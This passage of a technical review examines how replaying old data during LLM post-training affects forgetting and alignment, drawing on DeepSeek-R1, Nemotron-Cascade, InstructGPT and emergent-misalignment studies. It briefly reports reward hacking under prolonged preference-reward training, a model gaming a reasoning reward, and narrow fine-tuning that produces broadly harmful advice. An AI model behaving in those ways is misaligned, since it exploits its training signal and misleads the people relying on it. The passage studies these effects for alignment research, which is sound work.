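Yang and colleagues handled wasted prompts in their instruction-following stage with dynamic filtering, which removes groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Filtering alone does not restore the intended split. If the program refills the batch from a common pool, the new prompts will follow the split in the last row of the table. Refilling each domain to its quota would restore the intended split, but getting 128 useful prompts would take about 205 mathematics prompts, 128 code prompts and 32 chat prompts, or nearly three times as much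 generation. Developers should at least log the share of prompts that produce a gradient in each domain.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a pipeline that alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning:

1. **Cold start.** They fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. **Reasoning only.** GRPO on mathematics, code and logic followed, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps.
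3. **Mixed SFT.** The model from step 2 generated solutions, and the team kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them from the SFT data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.
4. **Mixed reinforcement learning.** This stage had 1,700 steps. General instruction prompts, with rewards from preference models, appeared only in the last 400.

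In the team's breakdown, general examples make up 22% of the 804,745 SFT examples but only 6% of the tokens, because they are much shorter than the mathematics and code solutions.

The team tested the model after every step. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness, with language models judging the responses. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

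| Test | Cold start | Reasoning only | Mixed SFT | Mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning alone did little harm to general performance, apart from a 3.8-point drop on ArenaHard. Most of the improvement in helpfulness came in the final stage, even though less than a quarter of its steps used preference rewards. Some of that gain may reflect the choice of test, since the team built the reward model's training data with ArenaHard's prompt format.

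These scores show how each stage changed the model, but not whether alternation was necessary. Testing that would require a run with general data in every stage. The decision to add preference rewards late is better supported, because the team observed reward hacking when training with those rewards ran longer.

Accounts of the third step conflict. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the team started again from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, while according to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the team continued from the model that had just finished reasoning training. Which data count as replay depends on the starting model. If the team started again from the pretrained model, the 600,000 stored solutions were the replay data, because only they carried over the reasoning ability. If the team continued from the reasoning model, the replay data were the 200,000 general examples.

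Later in 2025, DeepSeek merged the reinforcement learning stages for DeepSeek-V3.2. It first trained separate specialist models from one pretrained checkpoint for mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The specialists generated the training data for the final model, which then went through a single GRPO stage covering reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The roughly 85,000 agent tasks included 50,275 for web search and 24,667 for coding. Rules determined the rewards for reasoning and agent work, and a language model graded general responses against criteria specific to each prompt.

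DeepSeek credits the merged stage with avoiding the forgetting common in multi-stage training, but it reports no scores from a run that used the same data in sequence. The explanation is plausible because the model keeps practicing every domain that stays in the batch, but the batch example applies throughout such a stage. DeepSeek also found that the best KL strength varied by domain, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. Training on a mixed batch can drop the penalty on mathematics prompts and keep it on the others.

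### Nemotron-Cascade

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia took the opposite approach in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one domain at a time, starting with RLHF and continuing with instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They did this partly because a mixed batch has to wait for its slowest checks. A program can check a mathematical answer almost at once, but running code takes much longer. Separate stages also let the team tune the settings for each domain.

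The team reports that later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them. RLHF made responses less wordy, which helped with reasoning. After all the stages, the 8B model beat its SFT starting point on all 13 benchmarks for which the team gives the change, including by 17.9 points on ArenaHard and 0.7 on MMLU. This rules out a large net loss on those tests, but a comparison with the starting point can't show whether a skill improved a lot in its own stage and then lost part of that gain.

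The successor needed more protection. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and Yang and colleagues trained it on more kinds of task. They found that a well-chosen order reduces forgetting but "does not fully eliminate capability drift". They changed the order as follows:

1. Instruction following, for about 180 steps.
2. A mixed stage of about 70 steps, with roughly 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output.
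3. Distillation from earlier checkpoints.
4. RLHF.
5. Long documents, then competitive programming, then software engineering.

Yang and colleagues moved instruction-following training ahead of RLHF because it had lowered ArenaHard scores, while RLHF afterwards hardly affected instruction following. The mixed stage combines tasks with similar response lengths and checking times, and the team saw no benchmark decline when training on them together. This stage used only about 9,000 prompts, at 128 per step. The team thinks the best order depends on the model, and their two pipelines ordered instruction following and RLHF differently, which is a good reason to test either pipeline before copying it.

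The distillation stage is the part closest to replay. For a prompt from a given domain, the current model writes a response, and a teacher that is strong in that domain evaluates each token:

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the current model 0.4, the advantage is −1.39 and the token becomes less probable. On average, these updates lower the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. They work like a KL penalty, except that the prompts come from the domains that need protection. The mathematics teacher was the model's own SFT checkpoint, from before any reinforcement learning, so in mathematics the stage is a form of replay that trains the model toward its earlier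 token probabilities. Prompts where every answer is wrong still provide a gradient, because the teacher can correct individual tokens.

In a test on mathematics alone, GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0 within 30. One point is a small difference on a 30-problem competition. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160. But the teacher for those prompts came from an RLHF run, which the 52 steps don't include. Distillation efficiently recovers abilities from checkpoints a developer already has, but these results don't show that it takes less training to acquire those abilities in the first place.

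### Replay with changing weights

The labs' reports describe full pipelines, so they rarely isolate the effect of replay. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared runs with and without replay. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, on visual reasoning problems. In the replay runs, they added RefCOCO, in which the model locates a described object, and a set of images containing text to read. The replay data combined tasks with their own rewards and examples with a supervised loss. Only the run that tested a KL penalty used one.

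Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each objective during training. Let μ<sub>k</sub> be the average loss on objective *k* over the latest window of steps, μ̃<sub>k</sub> the average over the window before it, and σ<sub>k</sub> a measure of how much the loss fluctuated over both. The weight is

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

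where *K* is the number of objectives and *T* = 5. The model learns the required answer format early, for example, so the loss for format stops changing and its weight falls relative to objectives that are still moving.

The table shows some of the results. LISA tests whether the model can mark the right region of an image, OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, and MMBench is a general test. The last two columns show results on visual mathematics. Uniform replay draws equally from all sources, with constant weights.

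| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMBench | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 71.82 | 9.54 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 77.84 | 24.87 | 40.74 |
| Uniform replay | 65.18 | 38.06 | 75.34 | 22.13 | 36.07 |
| Uniform replay and a KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 73.11 | 18.42 | 33.98 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 78.52 | 25.11 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points. Phan and colleagues present this as evidence of significant forgetting, but only one of the other eight benchmark scores fell, by less than one point. Uniform replay prevented the fall on LISA but lowered the MathVerse score by 4.7 points. Adding a KL penalty to uniform replay gave no further protection on LISA and lowered the mathematics scores again. RECAP preserved both the LISA and mathematics scores. However, LISA closely resembles the replayed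 RefCOCO data, so it is a favourable test of how well replay protects general ability.

The weighting rule may not be the reason for RECAP's advantage over uniform replay. The table applies the formula to three invented objectives.

| Objective | Earlier loss | Latest loss | Score *s* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still improving | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Finished learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
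| Being forgotten | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The rule gives the lowest weight to the ability that is getting worse, because the ratio of earlier to latest loss falls below 1. A method meant to prevent forgetting should do the opposite. The weights also hardly differ. Late in training, the reasoning reward fluctuated most, but its second term was about 0.3, which would give it only 6% more weight than a stable objective. It is hard to see how such small adjustments produced a gain of 4.8 points on MathVerse, and the results table has no error bars. The experiment supports replay more strongly than it supports the weighting, which needs to be tested in repeated runs with different seeds.

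In a smaller experiment, the team trained the 3B version on several visual tasks with checkable rewards. RECAP beat uniform replay on all six tests, by 0.7 to 10.6 points. The untrained model scored only 6.2% on multiple-choice science questions, so much of the improvement there could have come from learning the answer format.

Replay also shortened the model's written reasoning to an average of 27 words, compared with 67 in the run trained on reasoning alone, while accuracy held up. Shorter reasoning makes a model faster, but Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that shortened reasoning could harm performance in mathematics, so length is worth tracking alongside scores. A replayed task also needs a reward that suits it. When Phan and colleagues rewarded written reasoning on every task, the model soon learned to write almost none before marking a region in an image. They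 later gave that reward only for problems that benefit from reasoning.

### Whether on-policy training needs less replay

If reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, much of this replay may be unnecessary. The main evidence that it causes little forgetting comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which linked forgetting to drift on the new task, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025).

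Lambert explains the mechanism through the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimizes a forward KL from the training data, so the model has to move to wherever those responses lie. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL from the optimal policy, which is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. For example, a hypothetical model might answer a chemistry question correctly in a terse style 30% of the time, correctly at length 10% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the terse answer three times as often as the long one, so it reinforces the terse answer more. When accuracy reaches 100%, the KL divergence from the old model is between 0.92, if the two styles keep their 3-to-1 ratio, and 1.20, if only terse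 answers remain. SFT on a dataset of long answers also reaches 100% accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.30, about twice that of reinforcement learning.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because of the data it trains on, not the algorithm. In *RL's Razor*, SFT on responses generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between new learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, resisted forgetting as well as GRPO did, and that the KL penalty didn't explain the resistance. The finding about the KL penalty matters for pipelines without one, such as Nemotron-Cascade 2.

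They also varied how fresh the data was. Fine-tuning only on responses from the initial model caused severe forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of each pass over the data reduced forgetting, though not as much as reinforcement learning did. The severe forgetting doesn't fit the KL explanation well. Correct responses from the initial model keep their old proportions relative to each other, so a model that matched them exactly would have moved as little as possible. Repeated training on a fixed sample may make the model's output much narrower than that distribution of correct responses. In the earlier experiments where a model's own saved answers prevented forgetting, the answers were to general instructions or old tasks, whereas here they were to the new task.

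*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) agrees with both studies. It compares reinforcement learning with SFT for teaching a model to predict the effects of its actions, and reinforcement learning caused less forgetting on nearly all benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage also fits the claim, since it left most general scores level or higher.

Other evidence shows that reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting. The decline on LISA occurred under GRPO, and Nvidia's second pipeline needed a stage to repair regressions, which its first pipeline did not have. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which models trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning lost abilities that had appeared partway through training, with forgetting scores from 6.4% to 56.1%. Such scores can overstate the loss if they count any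 problem that some earlier checkpoint solved and the final one did not. A model that had a 90% chance of solving each problem at each of 100 checkpoints would fail about 10% of them at the end and appear to have forgotten them. This effect is unlikely to fully explain scores at the upper end of the range.

The comparisons with SFT also match the methods on performance on only one new task. A commercial pipeline trains across many domains for as long as scores keep rising, so the model can drift much further than in a short experiment.

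Reinforcement learning therefore justifies starting with less replay, but it doesn't justify leaving old tasks out. With few extra resources, a developer can keep a few hundred checkable prompts from each earlier domain and measure the model's success rate on them throughout the run. If the rate falls in a domain, the developer can add other prompts from that domain to the training batch while the model can still solve some of them, and keep the measured set for evaluation. For abilities without a checker, such as translation or tone, the developer can use stored responses or an earlier checkpoint as a teacher instead of a reward.

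## Checking whether replay weakens alignment

Pretraining text includes insults, popular misconceptions and bad advice, and alignment training teaches a model not to repeat them. A developer who replays that text during alignment trains the model on both. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Dilution:** The model learns the new behaviour more slowly. Longer training may close the gap.
- **Reversal:** The model loses aligned behaviour it already had and goes back towards what the pretrained model did.
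- **No measurable effect:** Scores with and without replay differ by less than the test can detect.

You can't tell from a score at the end of training whether replay slowed the model's learning or undid some of what it had already learned. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests after a run with replay and 80% after a run without it. If it refused 40% before either run, replay slowed the learning, but if it refused 75%, the run with replay undid part of what the model had already learned.

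### InstructGPT's mixed results

Replay barely changed InstructGPT's human preference ratings, and raters still preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to those from the largest GPT-3. Other tests by Ouyang and colleagues were less reassuring.

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The team tested the models on it with a plain prompt, which shows six example questions and answers, and with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The table gives the share of answers that separately trained models judged true. The last column is PPO-ptx's gain over GPT-3 divided by PPO's gain over GPT-3.

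| Size and prompt | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, plain | 0.312 | 0.324 | 0.546 | 0.297 | None |
| 6B, plain | 0.220 | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.476 | 70% |
| 175B, plain | 0.284 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.712 | 91% |
| 1.3B, with instruction | 0.335 | 0.517 | 0.807 | 0.322 | None |
| 6B, with instruction | 0.348 | 0.659 | 0.760 | 0.494 | 35% |
| 175B, with instruction | 0.438 | 0.852 | 0.944 | 0.610 | 34% |

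With the plain prompt, adding replay removed the whole gain in the smallest model and very little of it in the largest. With the instruction, even the largest model kept only a third of its gain, answering falsely 39% of the time compared with 6% for PPO. A developer who tested only the largest model with the plain prompt would have concluded that replay was almost harmless.

The PPO figures are probably too high. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic metric overstated PPO's gains. If so, the table also overstates how much of those gains replay removed. Human ratings showed smaller but still significant improvements over GPT-3. On both measures, the smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

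The SFT column hints at which outcome occurred. At 1.3 billion parameters with the plain prompt, SFT had barely improved truthfulness, so there was little to reverse and dilution is the more likely explanation. At 175 billion with the instruction, PPO-ptx scored 24 points below the SFT baseline, which looks more like reversal. But the reinforcement learning runs started from a different SFT model, and the scores that would settle the question are missing from the published table.

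The bias tests need more care. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs contain pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". The team computed the model's probability for each sentence, rescaled the two to add up to 1, and took the entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the model assigns both sentences equal probability. An 80–20 split gives 0.72 bits and an 85–15 split gives 0.61. Higher entropy counts as less bias because the probabilities of the "he" and "she" sentences are closer together. Entropy doesn't depend on which sentence is more likely, so a model that assigned much higher probability to female mechanics would also count as biased.

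These are the results with no instruction in the prompt. An automatic classifier scored toxicity, and lower is better.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | PPO, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender (entropy) | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs (entropy) | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |

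With replay, all six scores returned to about GPT-3's values. This is the clearest sign in the InstructGPT experiments that replay restores old behaviour, but the reversal did little harm. PPO had made the models more certain in their choices, which counts as more bias, and replay undid that. PPO had hardly reduced toxicity at 175 billion parameters, so replay had almost no improvement to reverse.

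When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, the largest PPO-ptx model kept all of PPO's improvement in toxicity (0.196 for PPO-ptx, 0.205 for PPO and 0.233 for GPT-3), while the 6-billion-parameter model lost half of it. One possible explanation is that replay most affects prompts without an instruction because they resemble pretraining text. The TruthfulQA results don't fit that explanation, because the instruction made the loss larger there.

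None of these tests covers refusals. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data prioritized helpfulness, and the finished model gave tips on stealing from a grocery store when asked. The experiments therefore can't show whether replay makes a model less willing to refuse.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that their replay method may make undesirable behaviours more likely on some tasks if the pretraining data contains them. They suggest filtering the replay text for toxic content or adding synthetic instructions to it.

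### The elasticity argument

The main theoretical reason to expect reversal comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a language model elastic if a small amount of further training can return it to its pretrained behaviour. They derive this from data compression:

1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A text with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to store, so lowering the next-token loss shortens the compressed data.
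2. They represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are tokens and whose leaves carry the probabilities of whole responses. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree.
3. When a model compresses several datasets together, it learns the average of their probabilities, weighted by size:

$$p^{D}=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

4. They combine a large pretraining set *D*<sub>1</sub>, a small alignment set *D*<sub>2</sub> and an even smaller new set *D*<sub>3</sub>, and calculate how the compression of the first two changes as *D*<sub>3</sub> grows.

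Let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be normalized compression rates on the first two sets. The result is

$$\frac{dc_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{dc_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of alignment data, *k* is 10,000. A small disturbance would then change the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

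The derivation assumes that the leaf probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. They also define the normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so an increase should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. The theorem therefore supports the relative size of the two changes better than their direction, and the case for reversal depends on the experiments.

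The first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its earlier behavior than forward to its later behavior. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on instruction, truthfulness and safety data, saved three checkpoints during training, and collected each checkpoint's responses to held-out prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses and the reverse. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The losses are hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the target responses are, and the earlier checkpoints' responses may have been easier to predict.

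In the second, more informative experiment, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a few negative examples, then levelled off and ended lower. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on more text.

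The same pattern appeared when the team taught negative reviews first and positive ones second. A simpler reading is that behaviour learned from a small dataset, desirable or not, is easy to overwrite.

### Whether a little replay should reverse alignment

All of these runs trained the model on opposing examples or on other checkpoints' responses, with no alignment data mixed in. Replay during alignment is different because most web text isn't the opposite of aligned behaviour, and the model keeps training on the alignment examples. Ji and colleagues did not test pretraining text.

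Their argument still gives some idea of what to expect. In summarizing it, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends elasticity to individual training samples, says that the pull towards the pretrained distribution is orders of magnitude stronger than the pull of the alignment data. On that reading, even 1% replay might move the model back towards the pretrained distribution.

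The theorem doesn't imply this. It treats the new data as independent of the other two sets, whereas replay text comes from the pretraining set. Replaying 5 million tokens in the example above would only raise *k* from 10,000 to 10,000.05. The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training, but recent training affects a model far more than its share of the data would suggest. Otherwise, 100 million tokens of alignment data could hardly change a model that had already trained on a trillion.

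Applying the averaging formula only to the data in the current run is more useful. Suppose a certain kind of request is refused 95% of the time in the alignment examples and 5% of the time in pretraining text. The table shows how often a model that fits the mixture perfectly would refuse. The replay fraction is the share of examples that are replay, and every alignment example contains such a request.

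| Replay fraction | Every replay passage contains such a request | One passage in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| 89% | 15.0% | 94.3% |

Even in the middle column, which is an extreme case, 1% replay lowers refusals by less than a point. The effect grows steadily with the replay fraction. It depends most on how often the replay text shows the unwanted behaviour in situations like those in the alignment data. The calculation leaves out changes that spread between different inputs through shared weights, so a real model could do worse. The calculation applies to SFT; in RLHF, the replay coefficient also matters, and Alibaba's Qwen team warned that a large one weakens alignment considerably.

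The InstructGPT results also count against a general return to pretrained behaviour. Replay made up 89% of the examples in reinforcement learning, and the largest model still kept some or most of its gain in truthfulness. The smallest model lost all of its gain, whereas Ji and colleagues found that larger models rebound more. Their elasticity experiments are good evidence that later training on harmful examples can quickly undo alignment, but they aren't a reason to avoid small replay fractions.

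### What a small share of general data can do

A small share of well-behaved data can also prevent alignment from breaking down. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, a side effect of narrow fine-tuning, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful advice about everyday life. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its alignment training.

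They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. In some runs, they added about 270 ordinary question-and-answer examples, equal to 5% of the harmful data. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to the training subject, and a language model judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses to these questions and to questions on the training subject.

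| Training data | General, no defence | General, random 5% | General, selected 5% | General, KL penalty | In subject, no defence | In subject, selected 5% | In subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 |

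Mixing in randomly chosen general data reduced misalignment on general questions by an average of 87%. The model still learned the narrow behaviour in full, so there was no sign that the general data diluted the training. The KL penalty, computed on the new training data, also protected general behaviour but sometimes interfered with learning. It completely prevented the model from learning an artificial task in which arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, but it did not cause problems with questions in Faroese.

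The selected examples came from a comparison of two losses. For each candidate, the team computed the average loss per answer token under the aligned model, *L*<sub>al</sub>, and under several deliberately misaligned models, *L*<sub>mis</sub>. The score is

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.6. High scores go to answers that become much less likely when a model turns misaligned. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent on general questions, so the team removed them. The misaligned models came from subjects other than the one under test, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance what a customer will train on.

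Kaczér and colleagues counted a response as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so a defence could appear to work by making the model's responses incoherent. This happened to some extent with random data in the security run, where incoherent responses rose from 19% to 26%. But misaligned responses fell by 25 points, so incoherence explains less than a third of the improvement. With selected data, incoherence fell in all four subjects.

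In the 32-billion-parameter version, the average reductions were 82% with random data and 87% with selected data. Misalignment from medical training was the hardest to reduce, with 11.3% of responses still misaligned after adding random data. Each figure comes from a single run.

The team also alternated reinforcement learning on school mathematics with batches of ordinary SFT data. Accuracy was 90.7% with no added data, 91.3% with 5% and 93.7% with 20%, averaged over three seeds. The differences are within the noise, but there is no sign that the added data weakened the reinforcement learning.

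All of this data showed a well-behaved assistant answering questions. The experiments therefore support adding general instruction data as a safeguard, much like replaying earlier safety examples. They don't show that raw web text is equally safe. Kaczér and colleagues suggest selecting useful passages from a pretraining corpus as future work.

### Filtering and choosing the replay text

A developer who needs pretraining text to preserve capabilities can remove the worst of it first. Replay uses a small sample, so filtering it carefully takes much less work than filtering a whole corpus.

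*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how to score text for this purpose. Large language models rate samples on a five-level scale of risk, and about 600,000 rated samples help set the filtering thresholds. Two kinds of classifier then score the pretraining text, and each text keeps the higher of its two risk scores. This catches more unsafe text but also removes more harmless text. If two independent classifiers each catch 80% of unsafe documents and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, together they catch 96% and wrongly flag almost 10%. Medical, legal and historical writing is likely to be wrongly removed most often, and the developer may want replay to protect those subjects.

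Even a recent corpus may not be clean enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

A toxicity filter also misses much of what alignment training changes. InstructGPT's clearest loss was in truthfulness, and a polite web page that repeats a medical myth would pass the filter. Another unwanted behavior is continuing a document when the user wants an answer. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed more questions, including one about getting away with murder. Lists of questions are common on the web, and most are harmless, so the filter would keep them. Replaying fewer of them, or adding synthetic instructions as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, should reduce this behavior more than screening for offensive language.

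Reversing the score used by Kaczér and colleagues could help filter replay text. A passage is a reasonable candidate for removal if a misaligned model predicts it better than the aligned model does. Nobody has yet reported testing this filter.

Developers can also add text that supports the intended behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems. Training on more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while training on more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

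This is direct evidence that ordinary documents, not only conversations, can influence how a model behaves as an assistant. Developers therefore have reason to check replay text for stories and articles about AI as well as for toxicity. But Tice and colleagues changed the data during pretraining. A few million tokens of replay after alignment may have a much smaller effect, so developers should test the effect of such documents before relying on them.

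### A test protocol

The test has to show what replay changed, and whether more training would fix it.

1. **Choose the tests before training.** Measure refusals on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. Measure truthfulness with more than one prompt, and count informative answers separately, since a model that always says "I have no comment" would never say anything false. Include tests of the old capabilities and of the new task. Run everything on the starting model, because without those scores nobody can tell dilution from reversal.
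2. **Sweep the replay coefficient, including zero.** Around a candidate value of λ, try 0, λ/4, λ and 4λ. Every run should have the same starting model, alignment data and replay text. Add replay on top of the alignment data, because replacing some of that data would cause dilution by itself.
3. **Compare runs at the same new-task score.** Save checkpoints throughout each run. Choose a target score that the run without replay reaches, and compare each run at the first checkpoint that reaches it. In RLHF, use human ratings or a separate reward model for the target, not the reward model used in training.
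4. **Separate the effect of the text from the effect of the method.** Repeat the preferred setting with filtered replay text. If alignment scores improve and capabilities hold, the unfiltered text contained something harmful.
5. **Test reversal directly.** Take the finished model from the run without replay and train it briefly on the replay text alone. This is harsher than a real replay run because no alignment data resists the change. If alignment scores hardly move, reversal at a small fraction is unlikely.

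The invented results below show why the third step matters. The starting model refuses 70% of harmful requests, gives true answers to 50% of questions and scores 65 on a test of old capabilities. The last three columns come from the checkpoint that reaches the target score.

| Replay coefficient | Refusals at step 1,000 | Steps to reach target | Refusals at target | True answers at target | Old capabilities at target |
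|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1,000 | 92% | 70% | 52 |
| λ/4 | 90% | 1,100 | 92% | 70% | 60 |
| λ | 84% | 1,500 | 91% | 69% | 64 |
| 4λ | 66% | 3,000 | 64% | 48% | 65 |

At step 1,000, the run with coefficient λ seems to have lost eight points of refusals. At the target score, the difference is only one point, so replay mostly caused dilution, and the run needs 50% more training to reach the target. With 4λ, the run also reaches the target, but refusals and true answers end below the starting model's scores, which is a reversal that longer training hasn't fixed. If a run never reaches the target, the developer should report that and compare the scores at its best checkpoint.

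A report of "no measurable effect" needs a margin of error to be informative. If two models each refuse about 95% of 500 harmful requests, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points. With 5,000 requests, it is about 0.9 points. Giving both models the same requests and comparing the results request by request usually narrows the margin further. These margins reflect only the choice of requests, not variation between training runs, so the preferred setting and the run without replay also need several random seeds. The developer should decide beforehand how large a fall in refusals or truthfulness would be unacceptable, and use enough requests to detect it.

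## Finding out why replay failed

A model can lose old abilities even when its training includes replay. Raising the replay fraction, the usual response, fixes only some of the possible causes and makes others worse. A developer can usually identify the cause by comparing a few losses or doing one short extra training run.

### Too little capacity

A model can store only a limited amount of information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of two to four bits per parameter for transformers, so a model with six million parameters holds about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once pretraining has filled that space, the model can learn new material only by overwriting old material.

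They pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL loss on self-generated text as replay. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the replay coefficient set the balance between the two.

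A wider sweep showed the same pattern. The team stopped each run when it reached a target loss on Spanish or after 100 passes over the data. Every model reached the target with weak replay but forgot a lot. With strong replay, models forgot less, but the small and heavily trained ones never reached the target. Among models with equal pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

A developer should therefore suspect this problem when a sweep finds no replay coefficient that gives acceptable results on both old and new data. To confirm it, the developer can train on an even mix of the two until both losses level off. Marek and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small model from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish, and no mixture gave a low loss on both. If the losses level off above their targets, more replay won't help, and the developer needs to use a larger model,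 train on less new material or choose which old abilities to give up.

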